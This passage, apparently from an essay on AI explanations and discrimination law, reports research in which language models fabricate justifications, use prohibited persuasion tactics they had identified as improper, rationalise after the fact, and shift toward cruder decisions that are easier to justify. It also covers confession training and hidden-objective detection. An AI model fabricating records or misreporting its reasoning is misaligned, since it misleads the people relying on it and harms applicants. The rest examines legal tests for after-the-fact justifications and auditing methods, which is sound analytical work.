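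For the lender, the language model would first write the record and then answer a separate question about which claims it could not support. Rewarding the record and the confession separately removes an incentive to lie in the confession, but not the incentive to fabricate in the record. With no other check, a model could receive a reward of 0.8 for a fabricated justification and a further reward for confessing to it. The lender would know about the fabrication, which is an improvement, but it would have to act on the confession. If it cut the reward for the record during training, the model would again have an incentive to hide the fabrication.

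Training a model to be honest about simple facts may also make it more honest about other things. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) used 385 factual questions at high school level. Each appeared twice, once after a correct answer and once after a false one, and the model learned to say honestly whether its answer was true when asked. Because half the answers were correct, a model could not succeed by always admitting to a falsehood. According to *Split Personality Training*, models trained this way also became more likely to reveal hidden objectives that researchers had given them.

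*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights, which developers switch off while the main model works. Training the reporter therefore can't change the main model's behaviour. This protects the lender's decisions from side effects, but it doesn't make the main model more honest.

A confession can include only what the model identifies as false. Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutor models fabricated claims and asked whether these were accurate facts about the case. With more training for persuasion, the models wrongly judged more of the claims accurate, particularly when asked mid-trial. A lender could therefore receive a sincere confession that omits the worst fabrication, so it should recalculate the figures even when the model reports no problems.

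### Written principles and legal tests

A developer can also train a model on written principles and the reasons for them. A model that has learned why alternatives matter in law might look for them in situations that no rule describes. This approach suits proportionality, which depends more on judgement than on fixed rules.

Other rewards can undermine the principles. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that as reinforcement learning continued, a model shifted from genuinely reasoning about a written set of principles towards making excuses for what it was going to do anyway. Wei and colleagues saw something similar when they gave their prosecutors definitions of proper and improper tactics. Improper tactics fell at first, by 6% in one model and 14% in the other, but soon returned when the reward was for persuasion alone. In some cases, the model correctly identified the prohibited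 tactics in its reasoning but still used them in its speech.

Reciting the legal test is also much easier than applying it. Engel and colleagues put the Court's four-stage test in the prompt, but this did not significantly improve the models' predictions or reasoning. The predictions were right 73% of the time without help, and 96% when a program retrieved the relevant doctrine and organised it into a plan for analysing the case. These percentages are rough, because there were only 13 cases and the judgments may have been in the newer models' training data. This experiment and the one by Raina and colleagues both put the rules in the prompt, so neither shows how much training on the rules would add.

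Raina and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 included nearly every required step even without being told the test, but its analysis of proportionality was often shallow. In one case, a Turkish prison had withheld photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages, a point the model missed. The model predicted 77% to 82% of cases correctly, but always predicting a violation would have scored 77%. The quality of its reasoning in a case was almost unrelated to whether its prediction was right.

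Broader tests give similar results. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) report overall scores between 0.34 and 0.58 out of 1 for models reasoning about human rights scenarios. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models on constitutional reasoning and found that they gave the right label less than 70% of the time and were heavily influenced by logically irrelevant features. Newer models may do better, but a lender that wants to train on a model's judgements of proportionality should first check those judgements against decided cases, including some that the defendant won.

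### Decisions that are easy to defend

If the same training shapes both the decisions and the justifications, a model can earn more reward by making decisions that are easier to justify. Suppose the lender's model learns to refuse everyone who has missed a payment in the past two years. The explanation is short, accurate and easy to check. But if the rule catches the same 450 defaulters as the first model, it might also refuse 390 creditworthy people instead of 300, including 260 in group B instead of 200. The approval rates would then fall to 72% and 44%. Every refusal letter would give the true reason, but the model would refuse more creditworthy people in both groups.

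Hase and Potts found a mild version of this effect. On legal and everyday moral questions, the simulator got better at predicting how the model would respond to varied changes, but this was because the model's answers changed, not because its explanations improved. More consistent answers may be welcome, but they can also be cruder.

The same pressure can do good, because a model that can't justify its sensitivity to names might stop using them. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately train a model to behave as its explanations describe, since an explanation can be a good account of how the model should decide even when it misdescribes how the model actually does. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the results for applicants, which can't be judged from the quality of the explanations.

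The lender can limit the danger by freezing the credit model before training another model to write justifications, so that rewarding good justifications can't change the credit model's decisions. If it trains them together, it should run the same old applications through the system before and after training, and compare wrongful refusals and missed defaults in each group. Even with separate models, managers may start choosing credit models whose records are easiest to approve. The lender should therefore keep the records for the models it rejected, so a reviewer can see whether it passed over a better model because it was harder to explain.

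## Judging whether an organisation's justification was composed afterwards

Suppose several refused applicants from group B bring a claim over the lender's first model. Three months later, the lender produces a twelve-page justification with an aim, a validation study and a table of rejected alternatives. Every figure is correct when recalculated, but the claimants still suspect that the lender considered none of this before receiving their claim.

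A lender may still win even if it composed its justification afterwards. Courts treat a late justification differently depending on whether it defends a general rule or explains what happened to one person.

### British law on reasons that came later

In *Seldon v Clarkson Wright and Jakes* (2012), a law firm's partnership deed required partners to retire at the end of the year in which they turned 65. Mr Seldon, a partner, complained of age discrimination, which a British organisation may justify even when it is direct. The firm said the rule helped it to keep its associates, plan its workforce and avoid expelling partners for poor performance. It had no minute recording why it had adopted the rule.

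The UK Supreme Court did not count the missing minute against the firm. Lady Hale wrote that the aim must be the rule's actual objective, but may be an "ex post facto rationalisation" that nobody had expressed or even recognised when the firm adopted the rule. These points are consistent because she relied on *Petersen*, in which the European court told national judges to look for the reason for maintaining a rule, and an organisation may well keep a rule for a reason its founders never had. Lord Hope added that a tribunal must examine the justification as it stood when the firm applied the rule to the claimant.

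Under the judgment, a late justification can still be challenged. The judgment quotes a lower tribunal's view that judges may look "with particular care" at aims the rule-maker may never have had in mind. An aim must also fit the facts, so a firm that has no trouble recruiting young people may be unable to rely on a need to recruit them. The firm in the case also had to justify choosing 65 in particular, because some of its aims could have supported almost any retirement age. A lender with a cutoff of 60% risk has the same difficulty, because limiting losses is a reason to have a cutoff but does not explain why the lender set it at 60%.

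An organisation that never considered the effects of its rule may also lack the evidence to defend it. Legal Action Group's *R (Elias) v Secretary of State for Defence* summarises a 2006 case about compensation for British civilians whom Japan had interned in the Second World War. The government excluded anyone born outside the United Kingdom unless a parent or grandparent had been born there. Ms Elias, born in Hong Kong and interned from 1941 to 1945, received nothing. The Court of Appeal held that the government had failed to justify the rule, partly because it had not thought the scheme through or considered race discrimination in advance, which the law then required public bodies to do. According to the case digest *Secretary of State for Defence v Elias*, the court also applied a stringent standard because the rule came so close to direct discrimination by national origin.

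Lord Mance relied on *Elias* in the UK Supreme Court's 2009 judgment on JFS, an oversubscribed Jewish school in London. The school gave priority to children whom the Chief Rabbi's office recognised as Jewish, which usually depended on descent through the mother. The Court found direct discrimination, so his remarks about justification were not binding. He said that an after-the-fact justification "can prove difficult to show". The school had treated its religious aim as absolute and had weighed no alternatives until it lost in the Court of Appeal. As a result, nobody knew how often the policy got pupils interested in Orthodox practice, or how many children who were already interested it kept out.

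The trial judge had thought it "quite idle" to imagine that fuller consideration would have changed the policy. Lord Mance was less confident, but he said the test was whether the school could objectively justify its present policy, not what it would have done if it had considered the matter properly. On the evidence, the school could not justify the policy.

Some organisations can't settle on an aim even in court. In *O'Brien* (2013), part-time judges won a case against the Ministry of Justice, which had denied them pensions. *Part-time judges are entitled to pensions, Supreme Court rules* (Solicitors Journal, 2013) reports that the justices said the ministry had "struggled to explain" what it was trying to achieve.

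### American law on invented reasons and pretexts

American constitutional law is stricter when a public body classifies people by sex. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Virginia* (1996). The Virginia Military Institute, a state college, admitted only men. In the two years before the government sued, it received inquiries from 347 women and answered none. Virginia argued that an all-male college added diversity to the state's system of higher education. But an appeals court had found only one explicit official statement about distinctions by sex in the record, which was that colleges should treat people "without regard to sex".

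The Supreme Court ruled against Virginia in *United States v. Virginia*, holding that a state's justification for treating men and women differently must be "genuine, not hypothesized or invented post hoc in response to litigation". Judge Phillips, dissenting in the appeals court, had already complained of "rationalizations compelled by the exigencies of this litigation". He thought the state's real purpose was to preserve the college's historic character by keeping women out.

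This rule does not apply to private employers, but a worker can argue that a private employer's reason is a pretext, meaning a false reason that hides the real one. The standard method comes from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic whom the aircraft maker had laid off, took part in a protest that blocked roads to its plant. When he later applied for a job there, the company rejected him and cited the protest. The Supreme Court set out three steps: the worker shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer states a lawful reason, and the worker may then show that the reason is a pretext. The Court said it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparably serious.

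Even a true reason can fail to justify a decision if the organisation learned of it only afterwards. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper company dismissed a 62-year-old employee and learned only during her lawsuit that she had copied confidential documents. The Court held that this could reduce what she recovered but could not defeat her claim, because the company could not have dismissed her for something it didn't know.

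*McKennon* and *Seldon* can be reconciled. Mr Seldon's firm was defending a general rule, and a rule can be useful for reasons nobody had noticed. The newspaper in *McKennon* was explaining one dismissal, and a later discovery can't have caused an earlier decision. The lender may therefore support its credit model with an aim that it first wrote down last month, but it can't explain in the same way why its language model refused Fatima and approved Emily.

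### Should the timing count against the lender?

One argument for judging only the measure is that applicants gain or lose the same amount whenever the lender wrote down its reasons. If a court struck down a sound model because of poor paperwork, the lender could adopt it again the next day with better records. The lower tribunal in *Seldon* thought it would be unjust to condemn a rule that might be clearly justified merely because the people who made it did not have the aim in mind. A strict rule about timing would also favour large organisations, whose lawyers know what to write down.

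The case for examining the reasoning depends partly on incentives. If a justification written after a claim is as good as an earlier one, an organisation has little reason to look for a less harmful alternative until somebody sues, and most people never sue. One of the judges in *Elias* said the duty to consider race discrimination in advance is an important part of how the law achieves its aims, because lawsuits are not the only way to enforce it.

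There is also a statistical reason to distrust late evidence. Suppose the lender has no good justification but tries 20 unrelated analyses of its data, each with a 5% chance of giving a favourable result by luck. The chance that at least one is favourable is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the lender had committed itself to a single analysis, the chance would be 5%, but the finished document could look the same in both cases.

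A court can consider how late a reason was given without excluding it. It can accept an aim that the lender identified late, since that mostly requires argument, but be more sceptical of figures produced late, since the lender may have chosen them from many. An independent expert can remove much of that doubt by repeating the analysis on new data.

### People change their criteria to suit a candidate

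Organisations can compose a justification afterwards without anyone intending to deceive. *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) reports three studies in which people assessed men and women for jobs associated with one sex. In one, described in the University of California's hiring presentation *empirically based search practices*, participants considered a male or female applicant for police chief who was either streetwise or well educated. They rated the applicant on both qualities, rated how much each quality mattered for the job, and judged whether to hire the person.

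Participants rated the men's and women's credentials as equally strong, but across the studies they considered whatever credentials the candidate of the preferred sex had to be more important for the job. When they committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

Norton, Vandello and Darley had found a similar pattern in 2004. Their participants chose between a man and a woman for a job at a construction company, where one candidate had more education and the other had more experience. 75% of participants chose the man when he was better educated, but only 43% chose the woman when she was. Each choice was defensible on its own, and the pattern appeared only when the researchers compared the groups.

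Participants in these experiments judged imaginary applicants, and later experiments have not always found a bias. Two of them found little bias by sex or race in hiring decisions across the full samples, although white participants in the first judged an average-performing man more favourably than a similar woman. The research is therefore better evidence of how people can rationalise a preference than of how often employers do it.

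Language models can also appear to change their criteria, as GPT-3.5 did with the two candidates for the nursing job. That example does not show whether fixing the criteria first would help. An employer could find out by having the model assign weights to the criteria before it reads any CV, then checking whether its decisions follow those weights.

The lender can't copy the remedy exactly, because it has to look at results for each group when it searches for a less harmful model. But it can decide in advance how much worse a missed default is than a wrongful refusal. The ratio it chooses determines which of its two models makes less serious errors overall. A manager who already prefers the first model and then settles on a ratio of five to one may be doing what the participants did with the police chief's education.

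### How an auditor can test the lender's account

The auditor can begin by establishing when the lender stated its aim, chose its measure of disparity and compared alternatives. Emails, version histories and papers sent to outsiders are better evidence of this than a date typed at the top of a document, because they are harder to alter. If the five-to-one cost ratio first appears after the claim, it may still be correct, but the lender chose it knowing which model it would favour. Old documents may also contradict the new account, as Virginia's did.

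Next, she can check whether the lender applied its stated criteria consistently. Suppose refusal letters often cite unstable income, and she finds 120 applicants whose incomes were about equally unstable, 80 in group A and 40 in group B. The lender refused 24 of the 80 (30%) and 30 of the 40 (75%). This resembles the comparison with white workers that the Court suggested in *McDonnell Douglas*. The lender may reply that the applicants from group B also had larger debts. If so, debt was part of the reason and the letters left it out. The auditor should check the new reason in the same way, and become more suspicious if the lender responds to each comparison with another reason.

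She should then rerun the lender's analysis, first exactly as the lender did it and then with other reasonable choices. If the first model performs better only at some plausible cost ratios, the lender has to explain why it chose one of those.

She can also turn the lender's stated rule into a simple program and see whether it reproduces the decisions. Suppose the lender says that it refuses people who have missed two payments or whose debts exceed a set share of their income. Applied to the original 2,000 applicants, the rule gives these results:

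| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by both the model and the rule | 220 | 380 |
| Refused by the model only | 30 | 120 |
| Refused by the rule only | 70 | 30 |
| Approved by both | 680 | 470 |

The rule matches 1,750 of the 2,000 decisions, or 87.5%, which the lender might present as proof that its account is accurate, but the mismatches mostly favour group A. The model refused 120 people in group B whom the rule would have approved, compared with 30 in group A. It approved 70 people in group A whom the rule would have refused, compared with 30 in group B. The stated rule would have approved 71% of group A and 59% of group B, a gap of 12 percentage points. The real gap is 25 points, so the rule accounts for less than half of it.

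A simplified explanation can misrepresent a complex model. Even a rule that matches every decision might not be the one the model used, because another rule based on related facts could give the same results for these applicants.

Finally, the auditor can ask what result would have made the lender abandon its first model. A good answer is specific and was recorded before the lender saw the results, such as a policy of switching to any model that narrows the gap by at least five points and raises the cost of mistakes by no more than 3%. The second model narrows the gap by seven points but raises that cost by 3.8%, so the lender could keep the first model without breaking its own policy. A court could still find the 3% limit too low. If the lender can't name any result that would have changed its mind, its search for alternatives was a weak test of the first model. JFS's policy had this weakness,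 because the school treated its aim as overriding everything else.

The first and last of these checks can mislead, because an honest lender with poor records will do badly on them and a dishonest lender with good lawyers may do well. The comparisons with past decisions are harder to manipulate, because the lender made those decisions before it knew what it would have to explain. If the decisions closely fit the stated criteria in both groups, a missing record of a meeting matters much less.

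### What each kind of access allows

An auditor's conclusions depend on what the organisation lets her see.

| Access | What she can establish | What she can't establish from it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and application files | The size of the disparity, whether similar people got the same result, and whether the stated rule fits | What caused a particular decision, and when the lender arrived at its reasons |
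| The working model | Whether changing one fact changes the decision, including for applicants who never existed | Why the lender chose this model, and which others it rejected |
| Internal documents | The aim, its date, the alternatives and who made the choice | Whether the model behaves as the documents claim |

An auditor who has the model can construct matched pairs of applicants instead of hoping to find two real ones who are alike. She also needs the training data to build a rival model. Only internal documents can show directly that the lender wrote its justification afterwards. An organisation may be especially reluctant to release these documents, as Britain's benefits ministry was with the equality assessment of its fraud model.

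The Apple Card dispute shows how much access to records can matter. In 2019, users reported that they and their spouses had received very different credit limits despite sharing their finances. Mezei and Träger's *The Digital Equality Turn in the EU* uses the case to illustrate how hard it is to challenge a model from outside. New York's financial regulator, which could demand the bank's records, reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Neither the couples nor the bank could have settled the question in public without those records.

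### The European right to an explanation

Mezei and Träger warn that claimants in European discrimination cases lack access to training data and models, which leaves their legal protection "largely theoretical". Claimants can also seek information under data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. When the customer asked how the credit agency had reached its assessment, the agency cited trade secrecy.

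The Court of Justice held that a person in this position is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand the explanation, so a complicated formula is not enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. If the company claims some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

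Because of the words "actually applied", a plausible reason that played no part in the assessment would not meet the requirement. If the lender told Fatima that a steadier income would have changed the result, an auditor could check this by running the model again with a steadier income.

But the right concerns automated decisions about individuals, and it provides an explanation rather than a justification. Fatima could learn which facts counted against her without learning what the lender was trying to achieve, how it treated the rest of group B, or whether it had rejected a model that would have disadvantaged the group less. She would need other evidence to challenge the credit model as indirect discrimination.

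### Documents under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act could supply some of that evidence. It requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring, to test them and keep technical documentation. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) explains how equality bodies can use these duties. A body named by its government under Article 77 may request any documentation created under the Act that it needs for its work. If the documents are insufficient, it can ask the national market surveillance authority to organise tests of the system.

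Documents that a provider must write before selling a system can help show when it formed its justification. An equality body could compare the reasons in them with those the company gives after a complaint. However, Mittelstadt points out that companies mostly assess themselves, which is weaker than an outside assessment. Manufacturers also play a central part in writing the technical standards that will determine much of what the documents contain. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act's requirements, but this does not establish an objective justification under discrimination law, which depends on the particular use and its effects.

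The timetable is also a problem. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. Until those duties apply, providers do not have to create the documents that equality bodies would most want to see.

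### New York's audits and the British unions' proposal

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity. It need not examine whether the tool picks good workers or whether a less harmful one exists, so it can reveal a disparity without testing the employer's justification for it.

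Few employers appear to have published anything. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The others had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide whether theirs do. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

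Britain's Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, has proposed giving employers a stronger reason to audit. Under the TUC's *AI Bill*, which is not law, a worker who alleged discrimination through an AI system would not first have to establish facts that suggested it. The employer would have to prove that no discrimination had occurred. If it couldn't, it would still have a defence, provided that:

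1. it had not created or modified the system;
2. it had audited the system for discrimination at each stage of the supply chain before using it for high-risk decisions;
3. it had safeguards to remove the risk of discrimination after the audit, including monitored steps to stop staff using the system in a discriminatory way.

Tribunals would consider whether the employer had followed official guidance and technical standards, and whether an approved body had certified the system. An employer would lose the defence if it used the system for a purpose it had not envisaged when it acquired the system.

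The TUC proposal reverses the approach in *Seldon*, where the law firm could defend its rule without having considered the matter beforehand, as long as the rule was justified. Under the proposal, an employer that had failed to disprove discrimination could still escape liability because it had checked beforehand. An audit written after the claim would be no defence, so employers would have much less reason to write one.

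Under this defence, the worker might lose her claim against her employer even though the system had discriminated against her. The bill leaves other companies in the supply chain open to claims, but she may find it harder to sue a developer than her own employer. The defence would also depend heavily on the quality of the audit. If tribunals accepted a comparison of selection rates like New York's, an employer could qualify for it without knowing whether the tool served its aim or whether a less discriminatory one would have worked as well.
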